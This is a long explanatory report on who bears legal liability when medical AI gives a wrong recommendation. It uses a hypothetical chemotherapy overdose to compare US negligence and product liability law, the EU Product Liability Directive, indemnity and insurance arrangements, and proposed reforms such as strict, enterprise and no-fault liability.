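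| Negligence by HeartWise | Failed | Several reasons, including the licence and a lack of evidence |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived | A jury could find that its website helped persuade Sampson to go |
| Negligence by the doctors and clinic | Revived | They had never asked the trial court to dismiss this claim |
| Fraud by the clinic | Failed | No evidence that its waiting-room advertising changed what he did |

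The licence made the clinic's doctors responsible for interpreting scans, diagnosing patients and referring them to specialists. The court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering data correctly and for having accurate rules in its software, but the widow had neither alleged nor shown evidence of a mistake in either. She argued on appeal that the programme was badly designed, but her complaint had not said so and her experts did not support that claim. Her own cardiologist testified that the programme was meant for people in their fifties and that the clinic, not HeartWise, was at fault for using it on a 29-year-old. Her allegations also concerned medical care, which Alabama's malpractice statute governs, and both sides agreed that HeartWise was not a healthcare provider under that statute.

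The judgment therefore doesn't establish that a developer can avoid liability by stating in a contract that doctors make the final decision. A patient with evidence that Oncology-AI contains a wrong dosing rule could bring the kind of claim that Sampson's widow did not. The judgment also gives little guidance on doctors who rely on software. Mello and Guha write that the case could go to trial on the allegation that the doctors should have questioned the software's output, but the court revived that claim on procedural grounds without considering its merits.

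### Defects, warnings and products

American product liability law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect makes one item differ from its intended design, as when a file becomes corrupted during installation. A design defect affects every copy. To prove a design defect, most states require the patient to show that the injury was foreseeable and that the maker could reasonably have used a safer design. Ella might propose a design in which Oncology-AI doesn't recommend a dose without a recent kidney result, and an expert could test how many overdoses this would prevent and how often it would delay treatment.

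The third kind is an inadequate warning. Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device can usually meet its duty by adequately warning the doctor, who is expected to pass on what the patient needs to know. If Oncology-AI's developer clearly told oncologists that nobody had tested the tool in patients with failing kidneys, it probably wouldn't have to tell Ella. The rule doesn't protect a developer that didn't adequately warn the doctor. A court might find a sentence deep in a long manual inadequate if the screen displayed a confident recommendation. Ella would still have to show that a better warning would have changed her doctor's decision.

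The rule makes less sense for autonomous systems. When software renews a prescription without a clinician's approval, as in the later phases of Utah's trial, there is no doctor to receive the warning and apply it to the patient.

Many courts have doubted whether product liability covers software, because traditional products are physical objects. In one non-medical case that Mello and Guha discuss, a court dismissed a design claim partly because it did not consider an algorithm a product, and suggested that liability could conflict with the right to free speech. Other courts have allowed negligence claims against developers, which do not depend on whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of a companion chatbot, to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas in its conversations. Dosing software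 is more like an app's design than like speech, so the ruling is encouraging for patients like Ella, though it doesn't bind other courts.

Cases about medical AI are still rare. In October 2025 an executive at The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics that no documented American malpractice case had centred on AI. In November 2026 the researcher Martin Hilbert told Bettelheim that courts around the country were concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. That may be true of AI generally, but HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds no clear framework for claims against developers of medical AI. It notes that a wrong output may result from the tool, how a clinician used it, or both.

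### When federal approval blocks a claim

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, a patient's claim under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that it generally does so when a device has gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. A jury that found the design defective would in effect impose a requirement different from the FDA's. Patients can still bring some claims that the company broke the FDA's requirements.

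Most AI devices reach the market through an easier route called 510(k) clearance, in which the developer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed claims about a device cleared this way, because the FDA had compared it with an older product and had not set specific safety requirements for it.

The law is less clear for devices that use the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of devices with low or moderate risk. The FDA often sets special requirements for these devices, and manufacturers can argue that those requirements should block state claims too. Medical Economics reports that a Louisiana court considered this question in *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024). The case did not directly involve AI, but it could matter because many AI devices use this route.

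Ella's right to sue the developer could therefore depend on how Oncology-AI reached the market, which neither she nor her doctor is likely to know. If it was exempt as decision-support software that doctors can check, the FDA never reviewed it as a device, so its developer can't use this defence.

### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product, a point that is disputed in the United States. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) says that this includes AI systems. The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so many patients injured in the next few years will have to rely on it. If a developer keeps updating a product it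 first sold in 2025, the parties may well dispute which directive applies.

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's instructions, its foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, and its effect in combination with other products. A tool isn't defective just because the developer later releases a better one. One wrong dose wouldn't prove a defect either, since nobody can expect a dosing tool to be right every time. Ella would have a better argument if the tool often suggested too high a dose for patients with poor kidney function and its instructions didn't mention this. She could also argue that a busy doctor accepting a dose already filled in on the order form is a foreseeable use.

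The developer is liable without proof of carelessness. If it is outside the EU, Ella can also claim against the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. A hospital can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies Oncology-AI, for instance by retraining it on its own patients' data without the developer's involvement and then putting the new version into use. Organisations that develop a product for their own use, such as a hospital that builds its own dosing tool, also count as manufacturers. The Directive requires that the tool was put into use "in the course of a commercial activity", and public hospitals might argue that theirs was not. Using the tool does not make Ella's doctor a manufacturer, so any claim against her is still for negligence.

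### Easier proof in Europe

Ella must still prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the Directive helps her get evidence. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it has, as far as necessary and proportionate. This could include test results for patients with poor kidney function and complaints from other hospitals. The court can protect trade secrets and require the developer to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

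The court must also presume some facts unless the developer disproves them:

| What Ella shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The tool was defective |
| The tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The tool was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during ordinary or foreseeable use caused the harm | The tool was defective |
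| The tool was defective and her injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused her injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both |

The last row matters most for AI. Suppose an expert shows that Oncology-AI recommended unusually high doses for 30 of 40 patients with failing kidneys, but can't explain why. An American court might reject the claim because Ella hasn't identified the design defect. A European court could find a defect likely and presume it, leaving the developer to show that the doses had a good medical reason. Ella would still need evidence that a defect is likely, because the technology's complexity alone isn't enough.

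Claimants should also find it easier to rely on breaches of safety rules from August 2028, when the AI Act's oversight requirements begin to apply to medical devices. If Oncology-AI was supplied without a way for doctors to override its doses, and this caused the kind of harm an override is meant to prevent, Ella could use the breach to establish a defect.

The developer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, but not if the defect came from a software update under its control or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. It can also argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence would be weak if a simple analysis by kidney function would have revealed it.

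Blaming the doctor helps a developer less than it might in the United States. Under the Directive, a court cannot reduce the developer's liability on the ground that someone other than the patient also contributed to the harm, and a contract cannot limit what the developer owes the patient. A licence that leaves all decisions to doctors would therefore not protect the developer of a defective tool, although clear instructions to check each dose could affect how much safety a patient was entitled to expect.

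Ella would normally have three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. Her right to sue generally expires after ten years, though Wolf Theiss notes that this can extend to 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear.

### Which countries are ready

EU countries had to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported around August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. It found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. By late November, according to Wolf Theiss, Slovakia had also finished, but Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania had not adopted their drafts.

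Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in October, according to the coalition press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the law covers software and AI systems from 9 December.

The delays matter because a patient generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but this may be difficult if a statute clearly excludes software. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively if parliament adopts it late.

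National laws will also differ slightly. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany will keep that defence except for genetic engineering. Finland and Sweden have also proposed easing the burden of proof for claimants who face less than "excessive" difficulty, which may conflict with the Directive.

The EU considered a separate directive on AI liability but dropped it in 2025, so claims that a hospital or doctor used AI carelessly still depend on national law.

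The United Kingdom is not bound by the new Directive, and its Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not clearly cover software supplied on its own. Clyde & Co suggests that a scanner with built-in AI might count as a product while a chatbot might not, which would make a patient's rights depend on how the developer delivered the same model. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, plans to review the definition of a product.

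### What the evidence can prove

Ella's lawyer needs records to establish whether the hospital, the doctor or the developer was at fault. If Oncology-AI received the wrong kidney result, the fault may lie in the hospital's data link. If the data were right but the recommendation was wrong, the developer is a more likely target. A clear warning that the doctor ignored would strengthen the developer's case and weaken the doctor's.

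| Record | What it could prove | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The same version gives the same wrong dose when experts test it | The developer no longer has that version |
| Input log | The tool used a kidney result from six weeks earlier | The log contains the dose but not the data behind it |
| Copy of the screen | The form already contained 4,500 mg, with the warning on another page | The hospital has changed the layout and kept no copy |
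| Time stamps | The doctor accepted the dose after four seconds | She had already worked out the dose on paper |
| Incident reports | The developer knew about the fault before Ella's treatment | The reports concerned another version or another fault |

In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Mello advises hospitals to record which model version and software package they use. *Lowe v. Cerner* shows why they should also keep a copy of the interface, because software can store an order correctly while misleading the doctor who enters it.

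Incident reports can be powerful evidence of what a company or hospital knew. A developer that had received 12 reports of the same overdose before June would find it hard to argue that Ella's injury was unforeseeable. But American patients can't always get these reports, because federal law makes confidential many of those that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, to encourage staff to report mistakes. Facts in the medical record do not become confidential just because they also appear in such a report.

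Missing records have different consequences in the United States and the EU. In American federal courts, a judge can generally tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them. A routine deletion after six months, the minimum period for which the EU's AI Act will require many hospitals to keep logs, would probably not meet that test. The Directive's presumption of a defect applies without proof of bad intent, but only when a defendant fails to disclose evidence it has. If the developer deleted the logs long before the lawsuit, the presumption may therefore not apply, though the missing logs could help Ella show that proof is excessively difficult.

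Mello concludes from these problems of proof that a poorly performing tool nobody can understand may be less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a better one that is easy to explain, because lawyers can't show that the first one caused the harm. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat a lack of lawsuits as evidence that a tool is safe.

### How contracts and insurance move the cost

A court decides what each party owes Ella, but contracts can shift that cost to another party. Under an indemnity, one party agrees to cover another's losses. Mello and Guha suggest that developers should pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals for errors caused by misuse or poor deployment. They also recommend that contracts require minimum insurance and specify who monitors the tool.

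This division is sensible but hard to apply to some injuries. If Oncology-AI used an old kidney result because the hospital's laboratory link had failed, the hospital caused the bad input. But the developer could have designed the tool to reject old results. A contract that lists "output errors" and "misuse" but doesn't cover cases like this may lead to a second lawsuit after Ella's.

Bargaining power affects the contract terms. In 2024 Mello thought hospitals could demand indemnities and reject disclaimers that shifted liability to users, because many developers wanted customers and access to patient data. Hospitals buying from the largest AI companies may have less power. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, describes a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI labs over who will control AI agents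 and take responsibility for them. Some developers ask hospitals to indemnify them, which the American Medical Association opposes.

An indemnity is also worth only what the other party can pay. A start-up may promise to cover all losses but have only $500,000 in the bank. Many software contracts also limit the developer's total liability to the fees the customer paid.

Insurance can fill this gap if the policy covers the injury. Medical Economics reports that some American malpractice insurers have added terms for practices that rely heavily on AI, often limiting cover to FDA-approved uses. The Doctors Company said in 2025 that it had no AI exclusion. European insurers have begun using lower limits, higher deductibles or special conditions for unvalidated tools and for tools that doctors use outside their approved purpose. Clyde & Co warns of "silent AI", meaning policies that don't make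 clear whether they cover losses from AI-assisted decisions. Some developers are buying their own cover. Doctronic, the company renewing prescriptions in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance.

### Dividing an award

Suppose an American court awards Ella $1,000,000 and assigns 40% of the fault to her doctor, 25% to the hospital and 35% to the developer. For now, assume the doctor is an independent contractor, so the hospital isn't liable for the doctor's share.

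| Arrangement | Doctor pays | Hospital pays | Developer pays | Ella gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share | $400,000 | $250,000 | $350,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The hospital has indemnified the developer | $400,000 | $600,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| The developer has indemnified the hospital | $400,000 | $0 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The same, but the developer's indemnity is capped at $100,000 | $400,000 | $150,000 | $450,000 | $1,000,000 |
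| Ella can't sue the developer, and the others owe only their shares | $400,000 | $250,000 | $0 | $650,000 |
| Ella can't sue the developer, and the others owe the whole award | about $615,000 | about $385,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

In the last row, the doctor and hospital divide the award in proportion to their fault, so the doctor pays 40/65 of it and the hospital 25/65. If federal pre-emption prevents Ella from suing the developer, the FDA's approval has cost the doctor about $215,000 and the hospital about $135,000. Under the rule in the row above, it has cost Ella $350,000 instead. State law determines which rule applies.

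If the hospital employs the doctor, it normally pays her share too. In the first row, it then pays $650,000 instead of $250,000. In the second, where it has also indemnified the developer, it pays the full $1,000,000. Because of that indemnity, the developer pays nothing even though its tool was 35% to blame, and it has less financial reason to fix the tool.

Under the new European rules, Ella could claim the whole amount from the developer if the tool was defective, even though the doctor and hospital were also at fault. The developer could then try to recover $650,000 from them under national law. If they couldn't pay, the developer would bear the loss instead of Ella.

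In the second row, the hospital's insurance may not cover everything the hospital owes. Many liability policies exclude losses that the policyholder took on only by contract. The insurer might therefore pay the $250,000 for the hospital's own carelessness but refuse the $350,000 owed under the indemnity. The hospital would then have to pay that $350,000 from its own budget.

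## Proposed ways to assign liability

Ella can receive no compensation even when Oncology-AI was wrong and the dose injured her, if everyone took reasonable care and she can't identify a defect in the software. Lawyers, doctors and legislators have suggested seven main ways to deal with such injuries, from leaving the law unchanged to treating the AI system as a legal person.

A liability rule should compensate injured patients and give those who can prevent injuries a reason to do so. A rule can do one well and the other badly. For example, a public fund may pay patients quickly without making anyone more careful. Lawsuits for large sums may make doctors cautious but compensate only the few patients who win.

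### Letting the courts adapt negligence law

The simplest option is to pass no new law and rely on existing negligence law. Whoever was careless pays if the patient can prove the carelessness and the harm it caused. This gives everyone a reason to do what competent colleagues do. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes roughly this view of English law.

Courts can judge each tool by the evidence of how well it works. A judge can find one doctor negligent for trusting an untested chatbot and another for ignoring a proven cancer detector, even if no legislature foresaw either product. Statutes are harder to correct, and a law written for software that advises doctors may work poorly once software starts renewing prescriptions.

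The drawback is that fear of liability may lead doctors to reject good advice while the standard of care lags behind, as Price and colleagues warn in a passage quoted in AuntMinnie. The standard can catch up, but courts change it through judgments, and most claims settle first.

Professional guidelines could help establish what counts as responsible practice faster than further lawsuits would. For example, an oncology society could say which patients could reasonably receive Oncology-AI's higher doses, and a court could use that as evidence. This would help Ella's doctor more than Ella, who would still receive no compensation if everyone was careful.

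### The American Medical Association's plan

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants legislators to protect physicians. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the AMA published a framework on clinical AI liability on 29 October 2026. The framework gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. The AMA argues that doctors can't be the barrier against every fault in software that other people design and install, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA also uses the framework to criticise vendors' indemnity clauses.

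A 2019 AMA policy had already set out the underlying principle that liability should fall on those best placed to know an AI system's risks and to prevent the harm. For Oncology-AI, that party would often be the developer if the dosing rule is wrong, the hospital if the laboratory link has failed, and the doctor if she ignored a test result in front of her.

Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that the Federation of State Medical Boards suggested holding clinicians, not AI makers, liable for the technology's medical errors. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association told Law360 that this created a new duty for physicians, and argued for "shared liability" instead. The law professor Glenn Cohen was surprised by the emphasis on physicians and thought some liability should fall on hospitals that buy or introduce AI badly. The federation's advice mainly affects how physicians are disciplined,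 not how patients are compensated.

In November 2026 the AMA turned its principle into a request for federal and state laws. Bettelheim reports four main demands:

- Physicians should not be liable when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended.
- Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors should be responsible for harmful errors if they required the use of a particular product.
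- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance.
- They should also have to disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

In one of the AMA's examples, an AI system recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to verify the recommendation. If Oncology-AI used an old kidney result and showed Ella's doctor only the recommended dose, then under the AMA's approach Ella would bring a claim against the developer, and perhaps the hospital, instead of suing the doctor for malpractice.

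One objection is that a careful doctor isn't liable for this injury anyway, so the protection would either repeat existing law or excuse careless doctors. But it could still spare careful doctors years of defending a reasonable decision by ending a lawsuit early, and it would also protect them from jurors who judge the decision by its result. To get these benefits without excusing carelessness, a legislature could let a judge dismiss the claim at the outset unless the patient has evidence that the doctor ignored a warning or missed a fact she should have noticed.

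The term "as intended" also needs a definition. If the developer's instructions require doctors to verify every dose independently, a doctor who relies on Oncology-AI at all may be using it in an unintended way. The developer could therefore remove most of the protection by adding this requirement. A law could prevent this by disregarding instructions that nobody can follow in the time a hospital allows.

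It is also unclear when a tool counts as "required". Ella's hospital made Oncology-AI the default but let doctors override it. If an override takes five minutes of paperwork and a doctor has two minutes per patient, the tool is compulsory in practice, though the hospital could truthfully say that doctors were allowed to override it.

Compulsory insurance may be the most important part of the plan for Ella. If a law protects her doctor and the developer is bankrupt, she needs an insurer to pay. But an insurer generally pays only what its customer owes, so insurance wouldn't help if federal approval of the device blocks her claim against the developer. The law protecting her doctor could then leave her with nobody to sue. A law that protects physicians should therefore first ensure that patients have a claim against somebody else.

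### What hospitals, device makers and consumer groups want

Hospitals agree with the AMA that developers should do more. Bettelheim reports that they generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because hospitals can't easily find flaws in opaque software. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI and to avoid imposing monitoring duties that don't account for a product's actual risk.

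Both positions concern safety checks rather than compensation, but they affect later lawsuits. If the developer has to track every patient's doses, it will struggle to claim it didn't know that women with poor kidney function were getting too much. If nobody has to track them, Ella may have no evidence that a pattern exists. Hospitals have most of the data on patients' outcomes after treatment, so developers can't monitor results well without their help.

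Groups that represent injured people tend to care most about what those people must prove. When the European Commission proposed new rules for AI claims in 2022, BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, objected that victims would still have to prove fault in systems they couldn't understand. This objection may not conflict much with the AMA's plan, because a law could protect doctors and also make claims against developers easier. Protecting doctors without easing those claims would leave patients worse off.

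### An economic model of the doctor's choice

Protecting doctors from liability when they follow AI could make them follow it too often. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, use game theory to work out when liability encourages a doctor to agree with an AI system. They compare two extremes, an "Oracle" that gives an answer without reasons and an "AI Colleague" that explains its answers as well as a human colleague would.

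With the Oracle, they assume that the doctor pays nothing if her final decision is right. If she rejects a correct answer, she bears the whole loss, L. If she accepts a wrong one, she may share the loss with the manufacturer and pay only a fraction of it, s. When the AI has a probability p of being right, her expected costs are:

- if she agrees: (1 − p)sL
- if she disagrees: pL

Agreeing is cheaper whenever p is greater than s/(1 + s).

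| Share of the loss she bears after accepting a wrong answer | Agreeing is cheaper if the AI's chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| All of it | 50% |
| Half | 33% |
| One tenth | 9% |
| None | 0% |

The same arithmetic applies to a doctor's own estimate about one patient. Suppose Ella's doctor must choose between two doses and thinks there is only a 40% chance that Oncology-AI has picked the right one, so the other dose is the better choice for Ella. If the doctor would bear half the loss for accepting wrong advice, the doctor's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.5L, or 0.3L, for agreeing and 0.4L for disagreeing. The doctor is therefore safer giving the dose she thinks is probably wrong. Wei and colleagues call this a new frontier of defensive medicine.

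If a law protects doctors only when they follow the tool, agreeing with it carries less liability risk than overriding it, however inaccurate the tool is (last row of the table). Protecting reasonable overrides as well would remove this incentive to agree.

The AI Colleague changes the result because the doctor can examine its reasons. Wei and colleagues assume that she is then fully liable for every wrong decision. Her expected liability is L times the share of decisions that are still wrong after her review, which the filter formula for human oversight calculates. Reviewing each answer is better for her than always agreeing if she removes more errors than she adds.

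To find out when this happens, the model gives the doctor a diligence score k and the explanation a quality score E, both between 0 and 1. She catches a share kpE of the AI's errors and wrongly rejects a share (1 − k)(1 − pE) of its correct answers. Review then pays if k is greater than

(1 − pE) / [(1 − p)E + 1 − pE]

With perfect explanations, E is 1 and the threshold is 50% whatever the AI's accuracy. Wei and colleagues conclude that good explanations make independent judgement worthwhile even for a less diligent doctor, so regulators should consider explanations as well as accuracy when they certify medical AI. Wei and colleagues would hold the manufacturer solely responsible for harm that results when an explanation misrepresents how the system reached its answer and a diligent doctor couldn't have noticed.

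This conclusion depends on explanations being almost perfect. If E is 0.8, the same formula gives a threshold of 65% for an AI that is right 70% of the time, 86% for one right 95% of the time, and 96% for one right 99% of the time. With a very accurate tool and merely good explanations, most doctors would again do best by always agreeing with it.

The model is not based on data, and Wei and colleagues chose the payoffs for simplicity. They assume that better explanations always help doctors catch errors, but in experiments explanations and citations sometimes made wrong answers more convincing. They also treat almost every mistake as the doctor's legal fault, although negligence law excuses reasonable mistakes. A doctor who rejects correct advice to give Ella 4,500 mg and gives the usual 900 mg would probably not be liable, but in the model the doctor bears the whole loss. The model fits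 diagnosis better, since a radiologist has no standard answer to fall back on. The simple result about the Oracle is the model's most dependable.

### Two bills in the US Senate

In 2025 senators introduced two bills that would shift liability in opposite directions. Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would protect developers from civil lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI to serve a patient or client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish and update technical information about the model, including its known limits and failures. The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. Doctors would still be subject to ordinary malpractice law.

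Under the bill, the developer would give doctors the facts they need to judge the tool, and in return doctors would be responsible for how they use it. The AMA also wants these disclosures but would keep the developer liable. Disclosure alone does little for Ella if her doctor has no time to read it, or if nobody can detect the disclosed fault in a particular recommendation. If Congress protected developers while a state protected doctors, she might be unable to sue either over a faulty tool.

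The AI LEAD Act, from the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would instead define AI systems as products under federal law. People could sue a developer over a defective design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. A deployer could become liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Ella would no longer have to argue that software is a product, which American courts still disagree about, but she would still need an expert to identify the defect.

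Neither bill had left committee by the end of 2025, and the AMA was still asking Congress for legislation in November 2026. The bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, though senators can introduce them again.

### Strict liability for developers

Strict liability in its usual form, which the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to software, still requires an injured patient to prove a defect. A stronger version would make the developer pay whenever a clinician uses the tool as directed and a wrong recommendation injures a patient.

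One argument for holding developers liable without proof of carelessness is that they can fix the software. Suppose a check for missing kidney results would cost the developer $200,000 and prevent ten injuries, each of which costs a patient $100,000. A developer that expects to pay for all ten injuries, or $1 million, will add the check. If patients must prove carelessness and only one of the ten can, the developer expects to pay $100,000 and saves money by leaving the fault in place.

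Requiring patients to prove a defect weakens this incentive, because few can afford to do so. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases in 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016, and attribute this partly to the cost of litigation. They expect many patients to sue the doctor or hospital instead, even when the software was at fault. They also note that a diagnostic tool that misses a lesion might not count as defective, because a court could see this as poor performance rather than a lack of safety. Iong adds that a system may change after sale as it learns from new data, which could let the developer deny responsibility for what the system learned.

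Developers would object that a useful product could become too expensive to sell. If Oncology-AI prevents 100 overdoses a year and causes ten, the developer pays for the ten and receives nothing for preventing the 100. It could raise its price to cover the compensation, and hospitals should accept the increase if the tool saves them more than that. But hospitals don't pay for most overdoses today, because few injured patients win a claim, so a safer tool may save hospitals less money than it saves patients. Applying strict liability only to AI could therefore lead a hospital to keep a more dangerous manual method.

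### The EU directive that never became law

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 took a milder approach. Injured people would still have had to prove that a developer or user was at fault, but courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a patient proved that a developer or user had breached a duty meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, and the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the output. She would still have had to prove that the output injured her.

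In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. Many businesses welcomed the decision because they already faced the AI Act and the new product liability rules.

Ella probably lost little when the proposal was withdrawn. Its preamble said the new rules did not need to cover cases in which an AI system only advised a human who made the decision, because courts could trace the injury to the human's act. This reasoning does not account for automation bias or the difficulty of proving what appeared on a screen, and the rules would have left out most assistive AI in hospitals. The proposal would have been more useful to someone injured by software that acts on its own.

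### One claim against the hospital

Under enterprise liability, Ella would make one claim against the hospital for any injury caused by carelessness or faulty equipment in her care, without having to work out whether the doctor, the laboratory link or the software was to blame. Iong describes a version in which the hospital is liable for an AI system much as it is for an employee, however autonomous the system is. If this liability also covered errors that no one could reasonably have prevented, she would only have to prove that the AI was wrong and that its error injured her.

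European contract law already gives some patients part of this advantage. Wei and colleagues explain that the law typically presumes fault in a contract claim, so the defendant has to prove that it was diligent. In Italy, a patient also has ten years to bring a contract claim, compared with five for an ordinary injury claim.

Hospitals usually have the money to pay, and making them pay for every injury would give them a reason to allow doctors more than two minutes per patient. Doctors would also have less to fear from overriding the AI in good faith, because the claim would be against their employer.

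However, a hospital can't repair a developer's model, and it may see too few injuries to recognise a fault. If Oncology-AI gives one patient in 500 a dangerous dose, a hospital that uses it for 100 patients a year will see about one case every five years. A developer that supplies 200 such hospitals could learn of about 40 cases a year if the hospitals reported them. Iong warns that full liability could lead hospitals to avoid new tools or overspend on monitoring.

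The usual answer is that the hospital can pay Ella first and then recover the developer's share. This keeps her out of the dispute, but a small hospital may have signed an indemnity that prevents it from recovering anything. Enterprise liability therefore works best alongside rules that stop developers from using contracts to avoid paying for defects in their own products. Enterprise liability also doesn't fit every setting, since there might be no hospital to sue if Ella had used a chatbot at home.

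### Liability that grows with autonomy

In 2020 the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff and colleagues argued that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for harm caused by its output when clinicians use it properly. Abràmoff had founded the company that made the first autonomous system the FDA authorised to detect diabetic eye disease. A family doctor who uses such a system generally can't read a retinal photograph well enough to check the result, so threatening the doctor with liability won't make the diagnosis more accurate. In its 2019 policy, the AMA also says that developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept this liability and carry insurance for it.

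For assistive AI, the clinician or the hospital would remain liable under ordinary negligence law. Ella would have to prove carelessness if her doctor approved the dose. If Oncology-AI had sent the order to the pharmacy by itself, she would have to prove only that the system was used as directed, that its dose was wrong and that this dose injured her. Iong proposes a similar scale, in which physicians are liable for assistive AI and organisations take on more liability as systems become more autonomous.

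This matches liability to control, but it gives developers a reason to keep a doctor's signature in the process even if the doctor does nothing useful. A company could describe its product as assistive, add an "approve" button and leave the hospital to face the claims. Under Utah's agreement with Doctronic, the named physician can still be sued even when software renews a prescription alone.

The law could look at how people use the system rather than how it is labeled. Wei and colleagues cite radiology research suggesting that doctors judge most independently when the AI reads an image after them, and less so when it reads first or filters out images. A court could consider when the AI gave its output, how much time each doctor had, and whether the doctor saw the underlying data. A high rate of agreement wouldn't be enough to show that doctors had left the decisions to the AI, because they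 should usually agree with an excellent tool. But if they approved nearly every dose within three seconds, they weren't making those decisions, and the developer and the hospital would have known this from the logs.

Disputes would still arise near the boundary between the two classes. A system might select doses on its own for most patients and refer the rest to a doctor, and a missed referral could involve the developer's threshold, the hospital's settings and a doctor who never saw the case. A sliding scale gives a court more discretion than a strict division into two classes, but it makes liability harder to predict and insure.

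### Paying without finding fault

No-fault compensation would let Ella claim from a fund without proving that anyone was careless. Søren Holm, Catherine Stanton and Benjamin Bartlett argued in 2021 that AI strengthens the existing case for such schemes in healthcare, because patients will struggle to work out how a doctor and an AI system each contributed to an injury. Hospitals, developers or taxpayers could pay into the fund. Trial insurance in some European countries already covers drug trial participants in much the same way.

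New Zealand has had a general compensation scheme since 1974. It covers treatment injuries, pays up to 80% of lost earnings, and generally prevents patients from suing for compensation. The Nordic countries also have schemes for medical injuries. In Sweden and Denmark, compensation depends mainly on whether an experienced specialist could have avoided the injury.

Some patients with bad results get no compensation even under a no-fault scheme. New Zealand's scheme excludes injuries that are an ordinary consequence of treatment. Severe side effects are common in chemotherapy, so Ella might have to show that hers resulted from an unsuitable dose. She would also have to separate the effects of the dose from those of her cancer, which is difficult under any scheme.

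A fund could also weaken the incentive to prevent injuries, since a developer that pays a fixed fee gains nothing by improving its product. Suppose two dosing tools are each used for 100,000 treatments a year, and one causes five injuries while the other causes 50. If each injury costs the fund $100,000, a common fee would be $27.50 per treatment. If each developer instead pays for the injuries its own tool causes, the fee would be $5 per treatment for the safer tool and $50 for the other, which gives hospitals a reason to choose the safer one. The fund would need to identify the tool involved in each injury, but it could do so after paying the patient.

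Such a fund would probably receive more claims than courts do, because many injured patients never sue. Smaller payments and lower legal costs would offset some of the expense. The extra claims would also be useful, because a fund that receives claims for 40 similar overdoses can warn hospitals long before a court decides the first case. Patients may still want someone to explain the mistake, so there also needs to be a separate complaints process, along with medical boards that can act against careless doctors.

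A compensation fund only for injuries caused by AI would be hard to defend. Two women could receive the same overdose, one because of Oncology-AI and the other because a nurse misread a form, and only the first would be compensated. The first woman would also have to prove that AI played a part, which would revive some of the technical dispute the fund was meant to avoid. A fund for all medical injuries would avoid both problems, but it would be a much bigger reform than a change to AI law.

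### Making the AI system a legal person

Some scholars would let harmed patients sue the AI system itself. The system would be a legal person, as companies already are, so it wouldn't need to be conscious. Iong explains that supporters hope to close the responsibility gap that very autonomous systems could create. The system could carry insurance or have a compensation fund, and a court could order it to be corrected or removed from use.

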